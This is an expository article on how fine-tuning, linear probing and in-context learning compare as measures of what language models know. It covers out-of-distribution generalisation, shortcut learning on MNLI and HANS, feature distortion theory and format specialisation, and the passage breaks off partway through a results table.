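# Fine-tuning, out-of-distribution generality, and in-context learning as a measure of what language models know

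## Fine-tuning, in-context learning and distribution shift

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to words, given the surrounding words. Developers first train it on a large body of general text, which is called pretraining. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower dataset, usually for one task, and it changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In-context learning doesn't change the weights. Instead, the user puts instructions or worked examples in the prompt, the text the model receives as input, and the model continues from there. Researchers use both methods to find out what a model can do, but they disagree about which is more accurate, largely because a fine-tuned model can do very well on data like its training data and badly on other data.

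Natural language inference is a useful task for comparing the methods. The model receives a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair as entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise), contradiction or neutral. For example, the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". If the two people are swapped in the premise, it no longer entails the hypothesis, even though it contains the same words. MNLI, one of the most popular datasets for the task, has about 393,000 labelled training pairs collected through crowd workers.

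### Five ways to use a pretrained model

Pretraining needs no labels, because the text itself supplies the right answers. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, took about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, picked out 15% of the word pieces, hid most of those, and trained a network to recover them. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained the much larger GPT-3 to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over 300 billion tokens, mostly from the web. In either design the network turns its input, layer by layer, into lists of numbers, the features. A last layer, the head, turns the features into an answer. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, write this as

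$$f(x) = v^{\top} g_B(x),$$

where $x$ is the input, $g_B(x)$ is the features, $B$ stands for the weights that produce them, and $v$ is the head. During pretraining the head of a language model gives a score to every token in the vocabulary.

The least intrusive way to get an inference judgement from such a model is a zero-shot prompt, which changes no weights and uses no labelled pairs. The experimenter writes the premise, then the hypothesis, then a question. Brown and colleagues used "True, False, or Neither?" and compared the probabilities the model gave to the three answers.

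A few-shot prompt puts solved examples before the unsolved one. GPT-3 could fit 10 to 100 of them in its 2,048-token window. The weights do not change, so the adaptation lasts only as long as the prompt. With 32 examples, GPT-3 scored 69.0% on RTE, a two-label inference dataset, against 71.7% for a fine-tuned BERT, while every smaller version of GPT-3 stayed near chance. Later models need examples too. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested six Llama and Mistral models on five inference benchmarks and found poor zero-shot scores on all but one. A single example improved the scores a great deal, and the gains levelled off at about ten. Brown and colleagues called this use of examples in-context learning, but left open whether the model learns a task from the prompt or recognises one it met in pretraining.

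Linear probing does use training, though very little of it. The experimenter removes the word-prediction head, runs the labelled pairs through the network, and fits a new linear head to the features that come out. For the smaller BERT model, which summarises a sentence pair in 768 numbers, a three-label head has 2,304 weights. The other 110 million or so stay as pretraining left them. (Some writers also say "probing" for any test of what a model knows. Linear probing is only this.)

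Full fine-tuning with a new head starts from the same arrangement, but gradient descent changes the head and all the layers below it through a long series of small adjustments that each reduce the error on the labelled pairs. The new head normally starts from random numbers, which affects how the features change. Devlin and colleagues went through the MNLI training pairs three times, and their larger model scored 86.7% on the test set, beating the previous record by more than four points.

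It is also possible to fine-tune without a new head. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the usual reference for this approach, writes every task as text and trains the model to output the word "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction" through its ordinary word-prediction layer. The labelled data are the same as before, and the existing weights change. The model could in principle output some other word, such as "hamburger". This is useful because an experimenter can still prompt the model with other tasks and check how the training affected them, whereas a model with a three-label head can only return one of its three labels.

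A model tested with frozen weights may already have been fine-tuned. Developers fine-tune most public chatbots to follow instructions. Madaan and colleagues used only base models, which have had only pretraining, but many other studies include fine-tuned models.

### In-distribution and out-of-distribution

A test is in-distribution (ID) if its examples come from the same source as the data that someone used to adapt the model, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different one. Kumar and colleagues put it as two averages:

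$$L_{\text{id}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{id}}}[\ell(f(x),y)], \qquad L_{\text{ood}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{ood}}}[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

Here $\ell$ is the penalty for answering $f(x)$ when the right answer is $y$. The first average is over new examples from the distribution that supplied the training pairs, and the second is over examples from some other distribution. For a model fine-tuned on MNLI, unseen MNLI pairs are ID and pairs from a differently built dataset are OOD. With a few-shot prompt, the examples in the prompt take the place of the training pairs. A zero-shot prompt has no adaptation data, so ID and OOD can only be defined relative to the pretraining data.

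Under this definition, OOD data need not be new to the model. Kumar and colleagues assume that pretraining has already covered both in-distribution and OOD inputs, and study the effect of fine-tuning on only the in-distribution ones. But people often take "out-of-distribution" to mean "unlike anything the model has seen", which is very hard to establish for a large language model.

Few researchers can check whether a test item appeared in a model's pretraining data, because most developers do not publish that data. Developers who search their own data can also make mistakes. Brown and colleagues tried to remove benchmark items from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight recent language models on inference but could check overlap directly only for the OLMo models,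 whose developers publish their data. They searched the training mix of an earlier OLMo version and found the premises of 72% of the items in the first round of ANLI, an inference benchmark designed to fool models, and of 21% of MNLI items. They found long hypotheses in only 1–4% of cases. The premises were therefore often familiar even where the hypotheses were probably new, and it is not obvious whether such an item should count as seen or unseen.

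Even with open training data, it is unclear where to draw the line between ID and OOD. *LMD3* (2024) uses the simplest rule, on which text taken directly from the training corpus is ID and everything else is OOD. That rule is exact, but it counts a lightly reworded copy of a training text as OOD. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) studies such copies of test items, and the researchers think they have probably underestimated how common these are in closed corpora, because developers now deliberately produce rephrased text in bulk. *A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024) uses the term "OOD" more loosely. It classes ANLI as OOD because of its adversarial construction, but concedes that models may have seen it, so "hard" would be a better word.

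Vision researchers had the same problem. Li, Klein and colleagues point out in *LAION-C* (2025) that blur and compression artefacts, once standard OOD tests for image classifiers, are common in the web images that newer models train on. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) uses a web-scale training set of only natural photographs and finds that much of the apparent ability of CLIP, an image model, to handle other styles came from training on them.

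There are ways around this, but each has a drawback. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a small model from scratch on children's stories that should contain no typing errors, then adds errors to the test text. This isolates the shift, but only in a toy model. Evaluators can also write new items after a model's training data were collected, which guarantees new wording but not a new kind of problem. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) treats the matter as an open problem, because a drop in a pretrained model's score may reflect the distance between the test and all its earlier data combined, including the pretraining data.

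How much this distorts scores varies by benchmark. The effect looks small on inference benchmarks. Madaan and colleagues trained two models from scratch so that they could search the training data, and found virtually no inflation from overlapping text. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* raises a more basic objection to its own project, which is that developers may not need OOD generalisation if they can bring every common task into the training data. Covering tasks this way may satisfy a customer, but it does not show how general the model's abilities are.

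### How a shortcut passes one test and fails another

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data from the training distribution but fails on data from elsewhere. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network learned to classify the shapes by position, so it did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. No in-distribution test could have exposed this, because shape and position gave the same answer on every in-distribution image.

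The counterpart in language inference is word overlap, the rule of answering "entailment" if every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) reports 2,158 MNLI training pairs that support this rule and 261 that contradict it. About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise, which a second crude rule would catch. A model that adopts the shortcut therefore loses almost no accuracy in training.

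After fine-tuning on MNLI, BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. McCoy and colleagues then tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs they built so that rules such as relying on word overlap would fail. On pairs where the premise contained every word of the hypothesis but did not entail it, BERT was right 16% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the premise was passive, BERT was right every time the hypothesis followed from it and wrong every time the hypothesis reversed who did what to whom.

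Even without fine-tuning, a model can score well for poor reasons, because the cues are in the test items themselves. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight language models on 316 new pairs, with premises from web pages written after 1 September 2026. About half the pairs imitated MNLI's style, including its giveaway words (a "not" in the hypothesis often signals contradiction), and the rest avoided the best-known cues. With all the nouns deleted, every model kept more of its above-chance accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs (50–75%) than on the others (37–57%). When only nouns and verbs remained, which removed the giveaway words, the order reversed in all seven models tested this way. As far as outsiders can tell, none of the models had been trained on MNLI as the BERT model had. Yet they scored 93–98% on intact pairs without the cues, so they can evidently draw the inference. A good MNLI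 score would not have shown this, because the cues alone could have produced it. Most of the new pairs had only one human annotator, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

### Three questions behind one score

People use a benchmark score to answer three different questions, and the BERT experiment gives each a different answer.

A model can be trained to handle the reversed passives very well. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs of the difficult kinds to the training set, equal to about 8% of its original size, and BERT's accuracy on new pairs of those kinds rose to nearly 100%.

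After ordinary MNLI training, the result hardly carries over to these pairs. Even the larger training set did not give BERT a general grasp of the passive. When that set left out only the reversed passives, BERT again scored zero on them. When it left out only the passives where the hypothesis does follow, BERT scored zero on those instead, probably because it had learned to treat any passive premise as a sign that the hypothesis does not follow.

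We can't tell from these scores what the model knew before fine-tuning. The near-perfect score may be due to the added pairs, and the zero after ordinary MNLI training may have occurred because that training never required knowledge BERT already had. McCoy and colleagues favour this explanation of the zero. Earlier work had found BERT good at subject–verb agreement, which requires telling subjects from objects, and they thought it unlikely that a relatively small round of fine-tuning had changed what the model could represent. Their inference is reasonable, but it relies on evidence from a different task and on a disputed assumption about fine-tuning.

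Kumar and colleagues argue that full fine-tuning can distort good features, so that the model does worse out of distribution than if only a new head had been trained. A related view is that fine-tuning narrows what language models do, and that they keep answering in the format of the training task when the prompt specifies another. Brown and colleagues favour testing with the weights frozen, partly because models can learn shortcuts from narrow training sets. Other researchers reply that prompting understates a model's ability, and would fine-tune the model before measuring it. Some doubt that in-context learning generalises better than fine-tuning, and argue that fine-tuning does as well in a fair comparison. Others think the loss of generality depends mostly on the training method rather than on fine-tuning itself.

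## The case that fine-tuning distorts pretrained features

Kumar and colleagues argue that full fine-tuning can spoil good pretrained features. If they are right, a low OOD score after fine-tuning may result from the fine-tuning itself and be a poor guide to what the model had learned before it. They support their argument with a proof about a very simple network and experiments on image classifiers.

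### Why only some features change

The network in the proof has two layers and no nonlinear steps. It predicts a number

$$f(x) = v^{\top} B x,$$

where $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, the matrix $B$ turns them into $k$ features, and $v$ is the head. The right answer is $v_\star^{\top} B_\star x$, for some ideal features $B_\star$ and an ideal head $v_\star$. Kumar and colleagues have in mind something like 10,000 input numbers and 100 features, with training examples that cover about 5,000 of the 10,000 directions in which an input can vary.

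Fine-tuning reduces the squared error on the training examples, and gradient descent does this by moving $B$ a little at a time against the gradient

$$\nabla_B \widehat{L} = 2\sum_i r_i\, v\, x_i^{\top}, \qquad r_i = v^{\top} B x_i - y_i.$$

Here $r_i$ is the model's current error on training example $i$. Multiplying the gradient by another input $u$ shows how a step changes the features of $u$. Every term in the sum ends with a training input $x_i$, so each term of the result contains the product $x_i^{\top} u$, which is zero when $u$ is orthogonal to $x_i$. If $u$ is orthogonal to all the training inputs, its features $Bu$ therefore never change, while the features of the training inputs do.

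Unlike the features, the head is the same for all inputs. Fine-tuning fits it to the new features of the training inputs, but the model also applies it to inputs that still have their old features. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change in the features "feature distortion". Stretching all the features by the same factor would do no harm, since a smaller head could make up for it.

### A worked example

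In a simple example, each input is two numbers and the model has one feature. The correct output is the sum of the two numbers, so the true weights are $w = (1, 1)$. The pretrained feature direction, $(0.707, 0.707)$, already points the same way as $w$ and only needs scaling. The only training point is $(1, 0)$ and the OOD test point is $(0, 1)$, both with target 1.

Linear probing does not change the features. The training point has the feature value 0.707, so the head must be $1/0.707 = 1.414$. At $(0, 1)$ the model predicts $1.414 \times 0.707 = 1$, which is correct.

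Now fine-tune everything, starting from a head of zero. The second component of the feature direction stays at 0.707, because the training point is zero there. One more fact is needed to find the final values of the head $v$ and the first component $b_1$. When the steps are very small, $v^2$ and the squared length of $B$ always change by the same amount, because the gradient for each contains the other. Their difference is therefore constant, and it starts at $0 - 1 = -1$. Training stops when the model fits its one example, so

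$$v\,b_1 = 1, \qquad v^2 - (b_1^2 + 0.5) = -1.$$

The solution is $v = 0.884$ and $b_1 = 1.132$. At $(0, 1)$ the model predicts $0.884 \times 0.707 = 0.625$.

| Method | Final head | Final feature direction | Prediction at (1, 0) | Prediction at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 1.414 | (0.707, 0.707) | 1 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning from a zero head | 0.884 | (1.132, 0.707) | 1 | 0.625 |
| Fine-tuning from the probed head | 1.414 | (0.707, 0.707) | 1 | 1 |

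The last row shows the remedy that Kumar and colleagues propose, which is linear probing followed by full fine-tuning (LP-FT). The probed head already fits the training point, so the error $r_i$ is zero. The gradient is therefore zero too, and fine-tuning doesn't change the weights.

The fine-tuned model gets every input along the first axis right, so testing on those inputs would not reveal the problem. The pretrained feature direction weighted both numbers correctly, but an evaluator who looked only at the fine-tuned model's answer to $(0, 1)$ might conclude that pretraining had taught the model little about the second number.

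### The lower bound on OOD error

The theorem generalises the example to many features and any number of training points. Write $v_t$ and $B_t$ for the head and the features after training for time $t$. Then, for every $t$,

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}(v_t, B_t)} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0, S^{\perp})}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2} - \epsilon\right).$$

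The left side is the root mean squared error on OOD data. On the right, $\Sigma$ describes how much OOD inputs vary in each direction, and $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the least they vary in any direction. The vector $w_\star$ holds the true weights, and $k$ is the number of features. The argument depends on the other three quantities.

Feature quality is $\epsilon$, the distance between the pretrained features and the ideal ones, after rotating one set to match the other as well as possible. With perfect features, $\epsilon$ is zero and the bound is at its strongest. Worse features weaken this lower bound on error because, as Kumar and colleagues explain, the initial flaw in the features and the change that fine-tuning makes can cancel out, though they think this unlikely. This happens in the worked example if the pretrained direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$ instead. Linear probing then predicts 1.33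 at $(0, 1)$ and fine-tuning from zero predicts 0.73, which is slightly closer to the right answer of 1.

The head alignment error $\varphi$ measures how far the starting head $v_0$ is from the ideal head $v_\star$, and is defined by $\varphi^2 = |(v_0^{\top} v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^{\top} v_\star)^2|$. A random or zero head is usually far from the ideal one. In the example, starting the head at 1 instead of 0 raises the final prediction from 0.625 to 0.80.

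The angle term compares $R_0$, the input directions that the pretrained features respond to, with $S^{\perp}$, the directions missing from the training data. If some direction in $R_0$ lies entirely within the span of the training data, the cosine is zero and the bound gives no information. Otherwise the cosine is positive. In the worked example, with OOD inputs that vary equally in both directions, the right side of the bound is about 0.24 and the actual error is 0.375, so the bound is a reasonable size.

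The proof shows that if the head starts far from the ideal head, the fine-tuned model will make errors either in the directions covered by the training data or outside them. Fine-tuning cannot change the features outside the training data, so the model can only do well there if its head gets close to the ideal. To get there, the head has to move a long way, and because head and features change together, the features of the training inputs also move a long way. With a nearly ideal head and these altered features, the model gets the training directions wrong.

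Early stopping, which practitioners often use to avoid overfitting, doesn't help here because the bound holds throughout training. In the example, the prediction at $(0, 1)$ climbs steadily from 0 to 0.625 and never reaches 1, so stopping sooner only makes it worse.

As the pretrained features approach the ideal, the ratio of linear probing's OOD error to fine-tuning's approaches zero. But fine-tuning has lower in-distribution error whenever the features are imperfect, because no linear head can then fit the training data exactly, while fine-tuning can adjust the features until a linear head fits.

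The theorem covers only linear networks with squared error. It guarantees errors in only some directions outside the training data, though Kumar and colleagues conjecture that errors occur in all such directions. The proof for LP-FT covers only perfect features, where linear probing alone already makes no errors, so the evidence for adding the fine-tuning step comes from experiments.

### Ten distribution shifts in images

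Kumar and colleagues trained image classifiers on six datasets and tested them on ten OOD sets. Some of the shifts are large. In DomainNet, the models trained on sketches and were tested on photographs, clip art and paintings of the same things. In Living-17, they learned the class "bear" from black bears and sloth bears, then had to recognise brown bears and polar bears. In FMoW, they trained on satellite images of North America and were tested on images of Africa and Europe. Two of the shifts are deliberately small, because CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 are attempts to collect an existing dataset again by nearly the same procedure. Kumar and colleagues chose learning rates and stopping points using in-distribution data and used OOD data only for the final test.

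| Method | Average ID accuracy (%) | Average OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Linear probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten OOD sets, and the two exceptions were the two small shifts. Its advantage was 24 points on DomainNet and about 18 on each of two ImageNet variants (ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A), but only 2.5 to 6 points on the other five. All three large gaps came from versions of CLIP, which learned from web images and their captions. DomainNet is also unusual because linear probing was better there even in-distribution, by 89.4% to 84.5%, perhaps because the training set was fairly small. The DomainNet result therefore does not show a trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy. Without it, the average OOD gap shrinks from about 7 points to 5.

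LP-FT had the best average both in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD), but its OOD gain is unlikely to be just a result of its in-distribution gain. When the experimenters picked CIFAR-10 training checkpoints at which both methods scored 97.2% in-distribution, LP-FT scored 90.2% on the OOD set STL and ordinary fine-tuning scored 81.8%.

They also gave early stopping an unfair advantage by choosing each method's settings on the OOD data itself. Fine-tuning rose to 61.3% on average and linear probing to 67.1%. The ranking reversed only on the satellite dataset, where fine-tuning led by 40.2% to 37.1%. Stopping at a better time therefore recovered about two points of a seven-point deficit, as one would expect from the theorem.

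The theory also implies that fine-tuning should beat linear probing if the pretrained features are weak or the shift is small, and it did in both cases. With an older pretrained model, whose ImageNet accuracy was 10% worse, fine-tuning scored 71% on the OOD part of Living-17 and linear probing scored 66%. On CIFAR-10.1, where the shift is small, fine-tuning scored 92.3% and linear probing 82.7%. These tests are useful because they distinguish the theory from a looser one, on which changing the weights is always harmful.

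### Is distortion the cause?

Kumar and colleagues measured how far each image's features moved during training, because accuracy alone can't show whether the features failed in the way the theory describes. On Living-17, ordinary fine-tuning moved the features by an average of 0.0188 for in-distribution images and 0.0167 for OOD images. LP-FT moved them by only 0.0011 and 0.0009. Across five datasets and both training methods, the in-distribution features moved further than the OOD features in nine of the ten cases. The exception was ordinary fine-tuning on the satellite images.

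On Living-17, the OOD features moved 89% as far as the in-distribution ones. The direction of this difference fits the theory, but the difference is much smaller than in the proof, where features outside the training data do not move at all. Real OOD images have much in common with the training images, so most of the change reaches them too. The 11% difference could still do damage, but the measurement does not show that it caused the loss of accuracy. Features move much less under LP-FT, and its OOD scores are higher, which is better evidence that an ill-fitting starting head is part of the problem.

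How far the features move is also an imperfect measure of damage, because damage depends on whether the later layers can still use them. In the linear network, rotating the features and the head together moves every feature but changes no prediction. Conversely, *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) describes experiments that rotated a network's internal activations, which preserves the distances between them, but left the later layers unchanged. The effect on the network's behaviour depended on its state, so preserving those distances did not guarantee that the network would work as before.

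Work outside images gives the account some support, but the results vary greatly by model. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) compares fine-tuning with a frozen probe on models of brain-wave recordings. Fine-tuning did worse in 28 of 109 conditions. It hurt EEGPT in 19 of 24 conditions, lowering its score on one dataset from 53.6% to 34.0%, but improved CBraMod in 19 of 25. The researchers attribute the losses to feature distortion. They rule out one other explanation, a conflict with an added input adapter, because the worst losses came in runs without an adapter. But they did not try LP-FT, which would have tested the cause more directly.

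### Does probing first prevent the distortion?

Boursier and Flammarion (2026) accept that fine-tuning can distort pretrained features, but their paper, *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, is the most direct challenge to the remedy. They study a task that needs one feature the pretrained model lacks, in addition to those it has. Their network is still small, but its nonlinear step lets it learn a new feature in a way that the linear network cannot.

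They argue that in this setting LP-FT "only delays feature distortion". Linear probing can't use the missing feature, so the head compensates by giving the existing features the wrong weights. When full fine-tuning begins and the new feature starts to form, those weights have to be corrected. The head and the features now change at the same rate, so the old features shift during the correction. In a simulation with 20 pretrained features, LP-FT did well at first, then got worse, and finally distorted the old features about as much as ordinary fine-tuning.

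Two other methods did much better. One gives the head a far higher learning rate than the layers below, so that the head always fits the current features and training changes the old features little. Boursier and Flammarion prove that, in an idealised version of this method, the network can learn the new feature while keeping the old ones, and that the number of examples required does not grow with the number of old features. The other method penalises moving the lower layers' weights away from their pretrained values.

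Kumar and colleagues had tried both ideas on Living-17 and got a different ranking. On the OOD images, ordinary fine-tuning scored 77.7%, fine-tuning with a tenfold learning rate for the head scored 80.4%, fine-tuning with a penalty on moving the weights scored 80.0%, and LP-FT scored 82.6%. The results may be compatible because the experiments differed. Linear probing alone scored 82.2% on Living-17, so the pretrained features already had almost everything the task required. Kumar and colleagues also stopped training at the best validation score. Boursier and Flammarion withheld a necessary feature, kept training long after the best point, and tested on new data from the same task rather than on a distribution shift. Their result suggests that LP-FT is safe when the pretrained model already has the features a task needs, and less reliable when the model has to learn something new.

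Other remedies work on the finished weights, for example by averaging them with the original ones.

### How far this applies to language models

All ten shifts involve images, and fine-tuning always began with an untrained head. The closest equivalent in language is fine-tuning a model like BERT with a new head. Tomihari and Sato (2024) examined this in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, using RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT, on 13 text classification datasets.

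They extended the theory to networks with many nonlinear layers by assuming that training changes the weights only slightly, so that its effects are roughly linear. The change in the features $\phi(x)$ of an input is then

$$\phi_{\text{FT}}(x) - \phi_0(x) = \eta \sum_i \Theta(x, x_i)\, V_0^{\top} \delta_i.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $V_0$ is the starting head, and $\delta_i$ is the gap between the correct label of training example $i$ and the model's predicted probabilities. The term $\Theta(x, x_i)$ measures how much a training step on $x_i$ changes the features of $x$. In a linear network it reduces to the product $x^{\top} x_i$, which is zero for inputs at right angles to the training data. The result of Kumar and colleagues follows as a special case.

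Probing first makes $\delta_i$ smaller, which was the original explanation of why LP-FT works. Tomihari and Sato add that linear probing greatly increases the head's norm, or overall size (from about 1 to 120 on Amazon reviews), and that with a large head, a small change in the features is enough to change the answer. When they scaled the head up before fine-tuning, the features generally moved less. So LP-FT may preserve features partly because its head is large, not only because its head is accurate.

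The prediction about feature movement held up well on text. On the inference dataset RTE, for example, features moved a distance of 21.2 under ordinary fine-tuning and 3.3 under LP-FT. The accuracy results support the theory much less. Tomihari and Sato trained RoBERTa to classify the sentiment of Amazon reviews and tested it on three other sentiment datasets.

| Method | Amazon (ID) | Dynasent (OOD) | SemEval (OOD) | SST-5 (OOD) |
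|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 83.0 | 42.7 | 50.0 | 56.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 88.7 | 44.3 | 52.2 | 72.5 |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 88.9 | 45.4 | 52.0 | 73.8 |

On images, linear probing usually beat fine-tuning out of distribution, but here it did worse on all three OOD sets, by nearly 16 points on SST-5. LP-FT was about one point better than fine-tuning on two of the sets and slightly worse on the third, and the spread between training runs was about one to three points. Tomihari and Sato conclude that LP-FT makes the model more robust, but these differences are too small to give that conclusion much support.

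One explanation is that RoBERTa's features do not meet the theorem's conditions. Even on in-distribution text, linear probing scored only 57.7% on RTE, a two-way choice, compared with 74.7% for fine-tuning. If a linear head can't predict the answer from the features, they are not good in the sense the theorem requires, and fine-tuning can help by rearranging them. Kumar and colleagues expected the gap in favour of linear probing to grow as pretraining improves. RoBERTa-base dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, so a recent model might behave more like their image classifiers, though this is a guess that the sentiment results do not directly support.

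A deeper difficulty is that, in the same experiment, most of what fine-tuning did to the features seems to have carried over to the OOD data. The features moved about as far on the OOD reviews as on the Amazon ones. The head kept almost exactly the same norm during ordinary fine-tuning, and Tomihari and Sato's plot for another dataset shows it hardly moving from its random starting point. If the OOD features had stayed as pretraining left them, a nearly random head would have produced nearly random answers, but the fine-tuned model got 72.5% on SST-5, with three classes to choose from. The linear theory rules out this carry-over for inputs at right angles to the training data, but sentences about films have a good deal in common with product reviews.

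Wider evidence suggests that changing less of a language model helps out of distribution. *SAFT* (2024) tests sparse fine-tuning, which updates only a selected part of the weights, on a benchmark of five language tasks and twenty datasets. Full fine-tuning usually had the best or second-best in-distribution score, but the sparse method consistently beat it on out-of-distribution data. We would expect this pattern if fine-tuning distorts pretrained features. However, changing fewer weights may also reduce overfitting, and accuracy figures cannot separate the two explanations.

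### Fine-tuning without a new head

Much fine-tuning of language models keeps the word-prediction layer, which pretraining has already fitted to the features. With no untrained head, the theory gives less reason to expect distortion. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) formalize this idea in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They turn a task into a blank for the model to fill. To classify sentiment, for example, they might end the text with "This is" and a blank, then compare the model's scores for "great" and "terrible".

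Malladi and colleagues assume that a wider network predicts missing words better, and that an infinitely wide one would solve a suitably prompted task before any fine-tuning. The error at the start of training would then vanish. Because the error multiplies every term in the gradient, a network that starts with almost none can stay close to its pretrained state. A randomly initialised head cannot meet this condition, because even a perfect pretrained network would give wrong answers through it. In experiments on 14 language tasks, an approximation that treats the network as nearly fixed performed well only when the prompt was meaningful. Malladi and colleagues wanted to explain why fine-tuning on a few dozen examples doesn't overfit, and their results do not directly measure OOD damage. In question answering, however, prompt-based fine-tuning has proved more robust than training a new head.

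Fine-tuning can still distort features when the model starts with an existing head, because the size of the starting error matters more than whether the head is new. In the worked example, suppose the model starts with the perfect features and the head of 1.414, but a new task doubles all the right answers, so the training point $(1, 0)$ has target 2. Fine-tuning ends with a prediction of 1.20 at $(0, 1)$, where the right answer is 2, while linear probing gets it right. A language model could be in a similar position if it is fine-tuned on answers that it would hardly ever have given, such as arbitrary label words or answers in an unfamiliar format. If it already answers most of the examples correctly, fine-tuning distorts its features much less.

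Feature distortion is also a different failure from the shortcuts that BERT learned on MNLI, even though both produce high ID scores and low OOD scores. In the theory, linear probing finds the ideal head because the training data vary along every feature the model uses, which leaves only one head that fits. On MNLI, however, a head that relies on word overlap fits about as well as one that relies on grammar, so a linear probe on frozen features could learn the same shortcut. Freezing the features prevents distortion, but the head still has to learn from the training data which features to use.

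## The case that fine-tuning narrows what a language model does

Even if a language model keeps its word-prediction layer, fine-tuning it on one task often stops it from doing other tasks when prompted, and it gives answers that would make sense only for the task it was trained on. This problem is separate from feature distortion and makes knowledge harder to measure for a different reason, since a model that answers "True" to a trivia question may still have the correct answer stored in its weights.

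### Trivia questions answered with "True"

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual Google model with 13 billion parameters, on the inference dataset RTE, where the two answers were "True" and "False". During training they also tested the model on other tasks, with one worked example in each prompt. After 300 steps, 90% of its answers to trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, it gave one of those two answers more than 99% of the time when asked to translate from English into German. When asked for a one-sentence summary of a report on Lewis Hamilton's victory in the Italian Grand Prix, the fine-tuned model wrote "True", while the original model wrote a summary that wrongly said he had won the British Grand Prix.

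Wang and colleagues call this format specialisation. They use "format" to mean whatever the training answers have in common, including their language, length and punctuation. When they trained mT5 to translate English into French, for example, it responded to an English-to-German prompt in French.

After fine-tuning on OpenbookQA, a science test with answers A to D, mT5's accuracy on WiC fell from 49.7% to zero. WiC asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and the answer is "True" or "False", so a model that guesses between them gets about half the items right. To score zero, the fine-tuned model must have almost stopped giving either answer.

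### Why the format comes first

Wang and colleagues suspected that the model learns the answer format before it learns the task. To check, they made a copy of RTE with the labels shuffled at random. The answers in this copy are still always "True" or "False", but they have nothing to do with the sentences, so a model can learn only the format from them. For the same inputs, they then compared the gradient $g$ on the real data with the gradient $g_{\text{format}}$ on the shuffled data:

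$$\cos(g, g_{\text{format}}) = \frac{g \cdot g_{\text{format}}}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{format}}\rVert}.$$

A value of 1 means both datasets would move the weights in the same direction, and 0 means the directions are unrelated. At the start of fine-tuning the value was close to 1, so random labels would have produced almost the same first step as the real ones. It fell to about 0.2 by step 400, mostly after step 300, when nearly all the model's answers were already "True" or "False".

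The usual training loss makes this order likely. For a training pair with the correct label $y$, the gradient with respect to the score $z_k$ of token $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y],$$

where $p_k$ is the model's probability for that token, and the last term is 1 for the correct label and 0 for every other token. If the model starts with low probabilities for both labels, the main effect of any batch is to raise both words at the expense of everything else, and shuffling the labels hardly changes that. Once the two probabilities add up to nearly 1, the loss can only fall if probability moves from one word to the other, in a direction that depends on the label of each pair. Shuffling then makes a great difference.

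This test shows when the model learns the format. The timing is consistent with the model losing its other abilities because it learns the format, but the test doesn't show that this is the cause.

### Moving the format into a removable prompt

If the format causes the damage, storing the format outside the model's weights should help. Wang and colleagues tried this with a two-stage method, ProMoT (prompt tuning with model tuning).

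The method first freezes the whole model and places 100 trainable vectors, called a soft prompt, in front of the input. These vectors take the place of words but need not correspond to real ones. Gradient descent adjusts only the vectors for 5,000 steps. The soft prompt is then frozen but stays in front of every input while the model's own weights train for up to 1,000 steps. Because the prompt already produces answers in the right format, there is little need for the weights to encode that format. At test time, the experimenter keeps the soft prompt for tasks in the training format and removes it for all others.

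The table gives results on eight tasks that were not in the training data, after fine-tuning on RTE. Each prompt contained one example. The first two tasks are measured by accuracy, the questions by exact matches, and translation and summaries by standard overlap scores, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Task | Original mT5 | Standard fine-tuning | ProMoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB (inference) | 46.4 | 73.2 | 66.1 |
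| WiC (word meaning) | 49.7 | 50.0 | 51.4 |
| TriviaQA | 17.6 | 0.2 | 17.6 |
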